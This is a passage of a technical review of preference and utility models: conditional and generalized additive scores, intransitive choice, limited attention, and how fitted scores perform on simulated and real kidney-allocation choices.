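| Three | 27 | 26 | 27 × 2 | 80 |

With three context attributes, the conditional model has 80 free numbers, as many as a model that gives each of the 81 possible patients its own total score. It can therefore produce any pattern of total scores, so requiring it to add scores doesn't restrict it. Cousins and colleagues allow only one context attribute. Even then the model has 20 free numbers, more than twice as many as the additive model, not counting the choice of which of the four attributes is the context.

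The second study has five attributes, one of which, obesity, has five values. An additive model needs 12 numbers. A single context attribute raises this to 32, or to 44 if the context is obesity. Unrestricted total scores would need 404, more than the number of usable answers from the average participant.

A model with one context attribute allows interactions only between that attribute and the others. If dependents are the context in the first study, they can interact with each of the other three attributes. Each pair adds four free numbers, for a total of 8 + 3 × 4 = 20. The model excludes interactions among those three attributes. It cannot represent someone who overlooks heavy drinking only in patients with no criminal record, because neither drinking nor crimes is the context attribute. If the same person also ignores life gain in patients with dependents, no single context attribute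 can capture both interactions, because they have no attribute in common.

The model also excludes every three-way interaction between attributes, even when one of the three is the context. Suppose someone ignores drinking only in patients who have dependents and would also gain many years of life. Drinking and life gain then still interact among patients with dependents, so an additive model fails within that context.

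*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) represents interactions without choosing a context. Each attribute is either present or absent, and every combination of attributes can have its own parameter. An option's total is the sum of the parameters for all the combinations it contains. For the table with four patients, the parameters are 1.5 for a dependent, 1 for a high gain and −1 for the two together. Because the −1 applies to the pair, there is no need to decide which attribute modifies the other.

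A full model of n attributes has 2ⁿ − 1 parameters, or 15 for four attributes, so Gilbert and colleagues keep only the combinations needed to fit the stated preferences. In one of their examples, four attributes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and having the first three together subtracts 10. These five parameters reproduce the ranking of all sixteen options. A computer search showed that every model that fits the ranking must include these five, so no model with a single context attribute can fit it.

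A complete ranking is unusual, and with fewer comparisons, several sets of attribute combinations often fit equally well. The method then makes a prediction only if all the simplest models that fit agree on it. Robust ordinal regression considers every set of scores compatible with the comparisons, and this method extends that approach to uncertainty about which attributes interact.

### Generalized additive independence

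Conditional scores are a special case of a model that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced in 1967. In this model, the total score is a sum of sub-scores, each for a group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Bacchus and Grove (1995, online 2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, called this generalized additive independence, the name AI researchers now use.

The theory uses preferences between gambles. In an example from Bacchus and Grove, a person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy, and 0 to being neither. One gamble gives each of the four outcomes a 1/4 chance, for an expected utility of 2. Another gives a 1/2 chance of being both healthy and wealthy and a 1/2 chance of being neither, for an expected utility of 2.5. Both gambles offer a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, so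 someone with additive utilities would be indifferent between them, but this person prefers the second.

Generalized additive independence requires indifference in fewer cases, namely when two gambles give the same probabilities to every combination of values within each group of attributes. Fishburn proved that this condition holds if and only if the utility is a sum of sub-scores for those groups. The same algebra applies to total scores inferred from choice probabilities with a known link function.

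Bacchus and Grove studied a conditional version. Two sets of attributes X and Y are additively independent given a third set Z if the ordinary gamble test succeeds whenever Z is held fixed. This is the case if and only if the utility has the form

u = f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y)

If Z is the number of dependents, X the life gain and Y drinking, this is the conditional-score model with dependents as context. We can draw such models as graphs, with a point for each attribute and a line between attributes that remain dependent when all the others are fixed. Bacchus and Grove proved that for every utility function some graph shows exactly which conditional independencies hold. Each group in the sum is a set of points that are all connected to one another, and no other point is connected to all of them. A model with one context attribute has a star-shaped graph, with the context at the center.

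The graph of a simple sum can be uninformative. If u = f(x, y) + g(y, z) + k(x, z), all three attributes are connected, and fixing any one of them leaves the other two interacting. A model with one context attribute cannot represent this sum, while a model with two allows any total scores. Generalized additive independence describes it exactly, with three groups of two. For the four attributes of the first kidney study, a sum over all six pairs has 32 free numbers, compared with 44 for a model with two context attributes, even though the sum includes a pair that the other model leaves out.

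### What a sub-score means

Constants can move between any groups that share an attribute, just as they can between conditional scores. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005, online 2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, consider the sum u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃). Adding any function of x₂ to u₁ and subtracting it from u₂ leaves the total unchanged. Suppose that, with x₁ fixed, u₁ is 10 for one value of x₂ and 5 for another. Subtracting 5 from the first score and adding 5 to the second reverses their order, but every total stays the same if u₂ changes by the opposite amounts. A higher sub-score is therefore no evidence that the person prefers that combination.

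Grabisch and Labreuche give the general rule, which they credit to Fishburn. Two sets of sub-scores for the same groups of attributes produce the same totals if and only if they differ by functions of the attributes that groups share, plus constants, and the differences sum to zero. In a model with one context attribute, the groups share only the context, so these functions are the context-specific constants in the earlier table.

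Braziunas and Boutilier remove the ambiguity with what they call the canonical form. The analyst picks a default option and puts the groups in order. The first sub-score is the total score of an option that has the given values for the first group and default values elsewhere. Each later sub-score is calculated in the same way, minus whatever earlier groups have already counted. For two groups that share x₂, with a zero marking default values, this gives

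u₁(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, x₂, x₃⁰)

u₂(x₂, x₃) = u(x₁⁰, x₂, x₃) − u(x₁⁰, x₂, x₃⁰)

In the kidney example, suppose the default patient is a heavy drinker with no dependents and a low life gain. If the group containing life gain and dependents comes first, its sub-scores are the heavy drinkers' totals of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Not drinking then scores 0.8 whether or not the patient has a dependent, which gives Version B. If the group containing drinking and dependents comes first, the constant of 1.5 goes there instead, giving Version C.

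The canonical form also makes it easier to ask people for their preferences. To learn about one group, an analyst needs to fix only the attributes that share a group with its members, without mentioning the rest. The analyst needs to ask about complete options only to put the groups on a common scale, and two such options per group are enough. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007, online 2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, consider this important because people have trouble comparing options with more than five or six attributes.

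They also state that the canonical representation is unique and that all its parameters have a well-defined meaning. Grabisch and Labreuche dispute this because the sub-scores depend on the order of the groups. Once the analyst has fixed the default and the order, each sub-score is a definite combination of total scores, which the analyst can test against people's choices. But the sub-score describes only the options whose total scores are combined, and does not show how much the group matters to the person in general, as Versions B and C illustrate.

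A canonical sub-score can fall when attributes improve, even if the total never does. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example of the total x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂). With zero as the default for every attribute, one order of the groups gives the sub-scores 2x₂, x₁(x₃ + 1) and −min(x₁, x₂). The last falls as x₁ and x₂ rise together, so someone who read it alone would conclude that the person dislikes improvements in both.

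Grabisch and Labreuche prove that this is avoidable when attributes have finitely many values, no interaction involves more than two attributes, and the total never falls as an attribute improves. The total can then be split into sub-scores that are never negative and never fall as an attribute improves. In their example, the three terms of the original formula are such sub-scores. Checking each sub-score separately also takes much less work than checking the total, because the number of conditions grows with the square of the number of attributes instead of exponentially.

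This requirement rules out some choices of sub-scores but leaves more than one. It excludes Version C, where the sub-score for a high gain falls from 1 to 0 when the patient has a dependent, even though the patient's total rises. It allows Version B, and it also allows moving up to 0.5 of the constant from life gain to drinking.

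## Choices that depend on which options are paired

A conditional score depends on the other attributes of the same option, but for some people, how much an attribute matters depends on the rival option. Suppose a person ignores differences of less than two years in life gained. A patient who would gain 15 years then has an advantage over a rival who would gain 10, but not over one who would gain 14. No context attribute can represent this, because even the most flexible conditional model gives each patient a single total score, regardless of who the other patient is.

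### Comparing before adding

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, distinguished two ways of choosing between options with several attributes. A person can add up each option's attribute scores and then compare the totals, as in the additive model. Or the person can compare the options on one attribute at a time and then add up the results. Under this second procedure, the additive-difference rule, a person prefers x to y when

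φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0

Here uᵢ assigns a score to each value of attribute i, and the difference function φᵢ converts the gap between two scores into an advantage. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so one option's advantage is an equal disadvantage for the other. A link function converts the sum of these advantages into a choice probability.

If every difference function is linear, so that φᵢ(d) = tᵢd, the sum splits into a total for x minus a total for y, and the rule reduces to the additive model. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, only linear functions guarantee that the rule never produces a cycle. With two attributes, preferences are also transitive if the two functions are the same apart from a change of units, but the probabilities may still not fit a score-difference model. For example, if both functions cube the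 gap, a patient who is 2 ahead on one attribute and 1 behind on the other has an advantage of 8 − 1 = 7, while a patient who is 1 ahead on one and tied on the other has an advantage of 1. Both patients lead by 1 in total score, but the probabilities differ.

Tallying is an extreme version of the rule, in which a person counts the attributes on which each option is better and ignores the size of the gaps. Cousins and colleagues included a tallying decision-maker in their simulations. For example, three options could score A = (2, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 2) and C = (0, 2, 1) on three attributes.

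| Comparison | Gap on first attribute | Gap on second | Gap on third | Attributes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | +1 | −2 | 2 to 1 |
| B against C | +1 | −2 | +1 | 2 to 1 |
| C against A | −2 | +1 | +1 | 2 to 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a cycle that no total scores can reproduce.

Milder distortions produce the same cycle. If the difference function takes the square root of each gap's size and keeps its sign, each winner has an advantage of 1 + 1 − √2 ≈ 0.59 and, with a logistic link, wins with probability 0.64. If the function squares the gaps instead, the single large gap outweighs the two small ones and the cycle reverses, so B beats A with probability 0.88. The three options tie only if advantages are proportional to gaps.

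The constant-effect condition cannot detect whether choices depend on which options are paired. When two options differ in only one attribute, the gaps in all other attributes are zero and contribute nothing, whatever values the options share. The additive-difference rule therefore always satisfies the condition. The condition implies additive scores only if a score-difference model holds, and to test that, researchers have to compare options that differ in several attributes.

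Tversky gave two reasons to expect people to compare first. Values of the same attribute are in the same units, and a person can simplify a choice by canceling differences that are about equal. He expected people to add first when they see one option at a time, and to compare first when they see one attribute at a time.

### The cycle test

Xing (2026) shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that total scores with a logistic link exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If the scores exist, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are S(A) − S(B), S(B) − S(C) and S(C) − S(A), which add up to zero. Conversely, if every cycle adds up to zero, the scores can be built by giving one option a score of zero and following a chain of comparisons from it to each other option, adding the log-odds of each option over the one before it. The result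 doesn't depend on the chain, because two chains with different sums would form a cycle with a nonzero sum. The test requires that chains connect all the options and that no choice is certain.

In the square-root example, the log-odds add up to 3 × 0.59 = 1.76. To detect a sum of this size with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, a researcher would need about 33 answers to each of the three questions. One person could give that many answers, but only if the study repeats its questions.

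A nonzero sum can also result from using the wrong link. For the probit chooser in the earlier example of a false interaction, the log-odds around the cycle add up to −0.42, although probit scores fit perfectly. A wrong link can't explain the tallying cycle, because no increasing link can fit a majority cycle.

### Attention and reversed rankings

Xing attributes nonzero sums to limited attention. The model is

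log-odds = default + attention × (difference in value)

where value means what the person would judge after considering everything relevant. The default is a tendency to pick an option for some other reason, such as its position or a familiar format. Attention is zero or positive, and both it and the default can vary from pair to pair. The formula is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine options only as far as the effort seems worthwhile.

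If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the scores are only rescaled. If attention varies, a Bradley-Terry model can rank options wrongly even when the majority of choices favor the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the small attention levels at which this wrong ranking occurs.

| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Probability |
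|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.622 |

Let a and b be the fitted scores of A and B in units of 0.1, with C at zero. When log-odds are small and each pair is equally common in the data, fitting the model nearly amounts to minimizing

(a − b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 5)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4, so a = 8/3 and b = 10/3. The model ranks B above A, although people prefer A to B and A is the best option.

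When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins about 105 of its 200 comparisons, while B wins about 110 because it beats C so often. The ranking therefore depends on how often people see each pair. If people compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either one with C, the same choice probabilities would put A first.

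Choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. Suppose people choose x over y with probability 0.731, so that the log-odds are 1. The difference in value could be 1 with full attention, or 10 with an attention level of 0.1. It could also be zero with a default of 1, or −1 with full attention and a default of 2. Xing proves that for any values and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. Without defaults, the order of the values can be inferred from the choices but the distances between them cannot, as is also the case when the noise varies from pair to pair. Attention alone then cannot explain a majority cycle, since it can shrink a preference but not reverse it.

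An even split may therefore mean that two options are equally good, or that an important difference is hard to notice. Low attention also makes each choice less informative. If attention times the difference in value is 0.1, a researcher needs at least 324 choices to identify the better of two options with at most a 5 percent chance of error. If attention falls to a tenth, the minimum rises a hundredfold.

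Xing suggests recording response times too, and illustrates this with an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target, and fell to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Response times therefore carried some information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice carried almost none. But large differences were also easy to see in this task, so the experiment does not show whether response times can distinguish a hidden difference from a small one.

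Xing also applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of model scores could reproduce made up 4.2 percent of their total squared size. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, sampling noise alone produced an average share of 2.5 percent, and shares of 4.2 percent or more were rare (p = 0.008).

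The misfit is real but small, and the evidence for it weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each model. Xing describes the result as a rejection of every scalar score, but the simulations assumed a logistic link, so a different link could account for some or all of the excess. Pooling voters with different rankings could also cause it, as Xing acknowledges. If a third of voters rank three models ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though every voter is consistent.

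### Tversky's gambles

Tversky looked for cycles in individuals' choices. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step, the payoff fell by 25 cents and the probability rose by 1/24. He showed the probabilities only as sectors of a disk, which made small differences hard to judge. He expected some people to choose the higher payoff when two gambles were next to each other in this sequence and the higher probability when they were far apart.

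Eight of the 18 Harvard students who took a preliminary test showed this pattern. He invited those eight to five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed cycles, all in the expected direction. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reprints the first student's choices. The table arranges them by the number of steps between the gambles.

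| Steps apart | How often the student chose the higher payoff | Fitted additive-difference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% | 82% |
| 2 | 70%, 65%, 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 45%, 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

With a logistic link, the four one-step percentages imply that the student would choose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble 99.7 percent of the time, but the student did so 15 percent of the time. The last column comes from a simplified additive-difference model that Ranyard and colleagues fitted, in which the log-odds are 2.52 minus 0.98 for each step. With only these two parameters, the model comes close to all ten percentages.

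A second experiment used college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky screened 36 students, selected 15, and gave them applicants tailored to their earlier answers. Of the sets of three applicants, 31 percent produced a cycle, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected from transitive preferences plus random variation. None of the students realized that their choices were intransitive, and one who saw the record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

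Critics disputed both the statistics and the interpretation. Tversky had found significant violations of transitivity in five of the eight gamblers. According to Ranyard and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne discovered an error in his test in 1985 and, after correcting it, found significant violations in only one gambler. With more accurate methods, the count is now three. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, also note the objection that the analysis did not let each participant have a different true preference order.

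*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) argues that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences were never cyclic. In its example, a professor is offered two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and always agrees to meet a student at the closer one. She teaches near a different place on each of three days, so her ranking changes from ABC to BCA to CAB. Over many weeks she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although her ranking is transitive every day.

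Changing rankings cannot produce every pattern. For any three options, they require

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The professor is exactly at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time would exceed it, even though their majority choices form no cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found about as many violations as chance would produce.

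Even if this argument is right that people are rational, the additive choice model still fails. No total scores with an increasing link can reproduce the professor's choice frequencies, whether her preferences cycle or merely change. A researcher could fit separate scores for each day, but would first have to find out that the day affects her choices.

Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in all. For 41 of them, the best-supported model produces majority cycles, and for 27 it exceeds the limit for changing rankings. Most of these people are in both groups. Another 26 had taken only a preliminary test. Most of the 41 seemed to weigh the gaps against each other instead of ignoring gaps below a threshold. The results show that some people's choices depend on the pairing in a predictable way. The proportions can't be used to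 estimate how common cycles are in ordinary decisions, because the gambles were designed to produce cycles and two of the studies preselected participants.

### The same numbers in different pairs

Gambles have no correct ranking, so an odd choice may reflect an unusual preference rather than a mistake. *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (Mezzadri and Woodford, 2026) avoids this problem. The researchers asked 112 people which of two lists of seven numbers had the higher average, and paid them based on their answers. The numbers appeared two at a time, one from each list, for 0.5 or 0.9 seconds. In one condition, numbers of similar size appeared together. In the others, the researchers shifted one list so that each number appeared with one from a different part of the range.

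Participants answered correctly 74 percent of the time when similar numbers appeared together, but only 52 to 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, when similar numbers were separated. The lists were the same, so no model that values each list separately can explain the difference. However, the task encouraged people to compare within pairs, since they could not look back. People have more opportunity to evaluate each patient as a whole when a description of two patients stays on the screen.

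In a shorter example, the list 22, 53, 84 has a sum 9 higher than the list 20, 50, 80. Paired in this order, the first list is higher by 2, 3 and 4. If 20 is paired with 53, 50 with 84, and 80 with 22, the gaps are 33, 34 and −58, which still add up to 9. A person who adds the square roots of the gaps, keeping their signs, would still favor the first list, but one who adds their squares the same way would favor the second.

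The errors could also come from noise that depends on the gaps. In 2024, Shubatt and Yang proposed a model of comparison complexity in which a choice is harder when the advantages on different attributes conflict. Its central quantity is

consistency = |sum of the gaps| / sum of the gaps' sizes

In the example, consistency is 9/9 = 1 for the first pairing and 9/125 ≈ 0.07 for the second. In the version Mezzadri and Woodford tested, the probability of choosing the better option depends only on this ratio, apart from an adjustment for presentation order.

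A person can follow this model and still have additive scores. With the invented scores for the two kidney patients, patient A leads by 1.2 on dependents and trails by 0.5 on years of life, so consistency is 0.7/1.7 = 0.41. If one patient leads by 0.7 on years of life and the two are otherwise equal, consistency is 1. The difference in total score is 0.7 in both cases, but if we set the model's two free parameters to 1, people choose the higher-scoring patient with probability 0.66 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

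The model also predicts that when one patient is better on some attribute and worse on none, the size of the advantage does not affect the probability of choosing that patient. A patient with two dependents would then be chosen over a patient with one, one with one over one with none, and one with two over one with none, all with probability 0.84. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 1.67 instead of zero. A person can therefore fail the cycle test and still have additive scores, since the scores may determine which option is better while something else determines how reliably the person chooses it.

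Mezzadri and Woodford found that the best-fitting model varied between participants. A model that raises each gap to a power fitted best for 55 to 60 percent of them, models with gap-dependent noise for another 30 to 40 percent, and a model with undistorted gaps and constant noise for fewer than 10 percent. When the researchers added models that combine the power with gap-dependent noise, these fitted most participants best.

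### Adding a third option

Choices can also depend on options that a person does not choose. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) gives a hypothetical example in which 70 percent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 percent a trip to London, both with free coffee. If adding a trip to London without coffee raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40 percent, this is an attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Under Luce's rule, adding an option can never raise another option's probability. In a compromise effect, an option becomes more popular because it now lies between two extremes, as a mid-priced hotel does between a cheap one and a luxurious one.

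De Peuter and colleagues report that experimenters have found attraction effects in both group averages and individuals. These effects require at least three options, so they do not contradict scores fitted to pairs. But because of these effects, such scores may mispredict whom people would choose from a longer list of patients.

De Peuter and colleagues built a model in which people combine a noisy impression of each option's total value with noisy judgments of which option is better on each attribute. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model on held-out answers from four sets of human choices. On choices among three hotels, designed to produce attraction, compromise and similar effects, the new model's prediction error (negative log-likelihood) was 6.5 percent lower. An extended version of the model lowered the error by 4.5 percent even in a set with only two options per choice, where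 people picked the more compact voting district.

The district data also included separate rankings of six sets of districts. The correlation with people's rankings was 0.16 for the Bradley-Terry scores and 0.62 for the new model's scores, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Accounting for how people compare options may therefore improve the scores as well as the predictions.

Part of the gain in prediction may have a simpler explanation. The extended version borrows a mechanism from an earlier model, the linear context logit, in which the average of the options on offer changes each attribute's weight. With two options and one attribute, this gives

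(w + a(x + y)/2)(x − y) = (wx + ax²/2) − (wy + ay²/2)

The right-hand side is an ordinary difference between two nonlinear scores, one for each option. With several attributes, the mechanism can also reproduce ordinary interactions between the attributes of a single option. The Bradley-Terry model in these tests had linear scores, so outperforming it on pairs does not show that the value of an option depended on the option it was paired with.

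### Models of salience and attention

Bower and Balzano (2020) assume in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* that people notice only the attributes on which two options differ most. Their model selects a fixed number of these attributes for each pair, adds the weighted differences, and applies a logistic link. If people notice only one attribute, the three options from the tallying example form a cycle in the opposite direction. B beats A on the third attribute, A beats C on the first, and C beats B on the second.

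The model needs ordinary comparisons, but the analyst must know the attributes and the rule people use to select them. The choices then identify the weights under the same condition as in a linear additive model, except that only the selected attributes enter each equation. In the example, each pair isolates one attribute, so three pairs determine three weights. An ordinary additive model could not learn all three from the same pairs, because the gaps in the table's three rows add up to zero, leaving only two independent equations. The extra information comes entirely from the assumed selection rule. That rule may be wrong, since De Peuter and colleagues found that the model predicted no better than Bradley-Terry on any of their four datasets.

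*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) proposes an additive attention rule that uses only the options' ranks on each attribute. Each rank has a weight, and an option's choice probability is the attention-weighted average of its rank weights across the attributes. In the paper's three-option example, the weights for first, second and third place are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With two options and equal attention to each attribute, the rule is equivalent to probabilistic tallying, so it reproduces the tallying cycle.

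It also produces the attraction effect. Suppose attention is 0.6 for the first attribute and 0.9 for the second, option T is better on the first, and option R is better on the second. With only these two options, R is chosen more often. A decoy that is worse than T on both attributes but better than R on the first pushes R to third place on the first attribute, while T stays in second place on the second. T's probability is then (0.6 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/3)/2 = 0.300, and R's is (0.6 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 1/2)/2 = 0.275, so T is chosen more often than R.

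The rule cannot produce a compromise effect. When one option ranks second on both attributes and two others each rank first on one attribute and last on the other, the probability of choosing the middle option is the average of the other two probabilities, so it can never be more popular than both.

Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that certain unusual kinds of choices identify both the attention levels and the order of the options on each attribute. Learning the order requires observing choices between two options on a single attribute. Learning the attention levels requires offering one option on a single attribute and recording how often people decline it. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that online shops could supply such data, because customers filter products by one attribute at a time. A survey that always shows complete descriptions of two patients and requires an answer provides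 neither kind of data.

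## Kidney-allocation choices, simulated and real

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on choices by five simulated decision-makers and by 55 people. They wrote the rules for the simulated decision-makers, so they could compare the fitted scores with those rules. Nobody knows what rules the 55 people followed, so the main test on their answers was how often the model correctly predicted choices left out of the fitting.

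### The simulated decision-makers

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, and the simulated rules imitate what some interviewees described. Each simulated decision-maker made 1,000 choices between patients who differed in number of dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list and number of crimes.

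| Decision-maker | Rule | Can additive scores reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| DM1 | One point for the larger life gain, one for having dependents, one for waiting more than six years, then normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 | No, because of the life-gain point |
| DM2 | Prefers a patient with dependents, then the larger life gain, then the longer wait, then picks at random | Yes |
| DM3 | Adds the number of dependents, the rounded-down logarithm of life gain, and one point for waiting at least five years | Yes |
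| DM4 | Prefers the larger rounded-down logarithm of life gain, then more dependents, then the longer wait, then picks at random | Yes |
| DM5 | Counts the attributes on which each patient is better and picks at random if they tie | No |

DM2 and DM4 consider attributes in a strict order. A sum can do the same if each attribute's scores are large enough that the later attributes together cannot outweigh them. The printed rule for DM2 does not cover pairs in which neither patient has dependents, so the table assumes that DM2 then considers life gain. DM3's rounding gives many different patients equal scores. For example, with natural logarithms, every life gain from 8 to 20 years scores 2.

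DM1 gives its life-gain point to whichever patient would gain more years, whether the difference is one year or twenty. If three otherwise identical patients would gain 10, 20 and 30 years, DM1 chooses the patient with more years with probability 0.841 in all three pairs. A model that gives each patient a total score and applies a strictly increasing link to the difference in scores cannot reproduce this. The score difference between 10 and 30 years would be the sum of the other two differences, so that pair would have a higher probability. DM5 treats every attribute the way DM1 treats life gain, and its choices can form cycles.

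None of the five satisfies the axioms behind the model. For DM1, two steps with a probability of 0.841 each combine to 0.841 if both are gains in years of life, but to 0.977 if one is having dependents and the other is a long wait. Weak transitivity requires the same result in both cases. The other four also violate weak transitivity, because they choose with certainty except in ties. The simulations can therefore show how well the fitting method works on additive or nearly additive rules, but they don't test the theorem.

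### Fitting the scores

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each decision-maker, simulated or human. The model gives a score to every value of every attribute, and an attribute's scores may only rise or only fall as its value increases. The program averages the attribute scores, which is the same as adding them apart from the units, and predicts that the patient with the higher average will get the kidney. (The appendix calls this averaging a tallying heuristic, but unlike DM5's rule it takes the size of each difference into account.)

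They tried two measures of error. Cross-entropy loss uses the logistic link and equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Hinge loss uses no probabilities. It is zero if the chosen patient's score is at least one point higher than the other patient's, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Hinge loss suits predicting which patient will be chosen, but the resulting scores are not log-odds.

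For the human data, the model always has one context attribute. The program sets aside a fifth of the training answers and chooses the candidate that predicts them best. The penalty on differences between an attribute's scores in different contexts has a weight of 0.001. For the simulated data, the context is always empty, so each attribute has a single set of scores.

Cousins and colleagues trained each model on a random 70 percent of the choices, tested it on the other 30 percent, and repeated this 20 times. For a person with 383 usable answers, each split provides about 214 for fitting each candidate model, 54 for selecting the context and 115 for testing. Each of the 54 answers changes the validation accuracy by almost 2 percentage points, so chance can easily decide between two contexts that predict about equally well.

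The table shows the average accuracy of the main models, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Model | Simulated | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins and colleagues, cross-entropy loss | 0.89 (0.10) | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) |
| Cousins and colleagues, hinge loss | 0.89 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.06) |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 (0.07) | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) |
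| Generalized additive model | 0.88 (0.08) | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) |
| Neural network classifier | 0.87 (0.08) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) |
| Bradley-Terry with neural network scores | 0.77 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.06) |
| Drift diffusion | – | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.88 (0.05) |
| Decision tree | 0.82 (0.11) | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) |

### What the simulations recovered

On the simulated choices, the additive model averages 0.89 with either loss, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression, which allows only linear scores. Most of the advantage probably comes from allowing nonlinear scores at all, since a standard generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve to each attribute, reaches 0.88. When Cousins and colleagues varied the training set from 10 to 100 comparisons, their model also needed fewer comparisons than the others to reach high accuracy.

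Accuracy matters less here than whether the fitted scores match the rule. For DM1, they match on two attributes. The score for dependents jumps between zero and one dependent, and the score for waiting time jumps after six years. Logistic regression has to spread each jump evenly over the attribute's whole range. The decision tree does not show the thresholds clearly either.

These differences hardly affect the predictions. The additive model correctly predicts 76 percent of DM1's choices, logistic regression 74 percent and the decision tree 68 percent. DM1's choices are noisy, so even someone who knew the rule exactly would predict only about 80 percent of them, assuming patients are equally likely to have zero, one or two dependents and half have waited more than six years. Logistic regression gets the shape of both thresholds wrong but is only 2 percentage points less accurate than the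 additive model, because the same patient usually scores higher with either shape.

The fitted score for life gain is easier to misread. DM1 gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, no matter how many more. If life gains are evenly spread, the additive score closest to this rule (by least squares) is a straight line, because each extra year puts a patient ahead of the same number of additional patients. Someone reading the fitted scores would wrongly conclude that DM1 values every year equally.

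The same reasoning applies to all of DM5's attributes, so the best additive approximation to tallying is close to linear and flexible scores add little. This would explain why DM5 is the only simulated decision-maker for whom the additive model did not predict better than both logistic regression and the neural network classifier.

The simulations do not cover the new part of the model, which lets one attribute change how another counts. No simulated decision-maker was designed to have such an attribute, and the context was always empty. Cousins and colleagues therefore never tested their procedure for selecting a context on choices for which they knew the correct context. It would be useful to simulate a decision-maker who ignores life gain in patients with dependents, to see how often the procedure selects dependents, and a purely additive decision-maker, to see how often it reports an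 interaction that does not exist.

### The two human studies

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected the human answers for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two through Prolific, an online platform, and asked them 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most questions paired two randomly generated patients. The others were attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant, and six questions repeated in every session.

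Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated questions so that only random pairs remained, and they dropped every session in which a person failed an attention check. This left 15 people in Study One, with an average of about 383 answers each, and 40 people in Study Two, with about 330 each.

The earlier figures of 81 possible patients in Study One and 405 in Study Two follow from the value lists in Cousins and colleagues' appendix. For Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues list more values, such as six levels of weekly working hours, and their count of 5,760,000 possible pairs implies 2,400 patients. If the models used these original values, a conditional model for Study Two would have 67 to 89 free parameters, depending on the context, and only about 185 answers to fit them. With either count, both studies have too few possible patients to satisfy codomain span.

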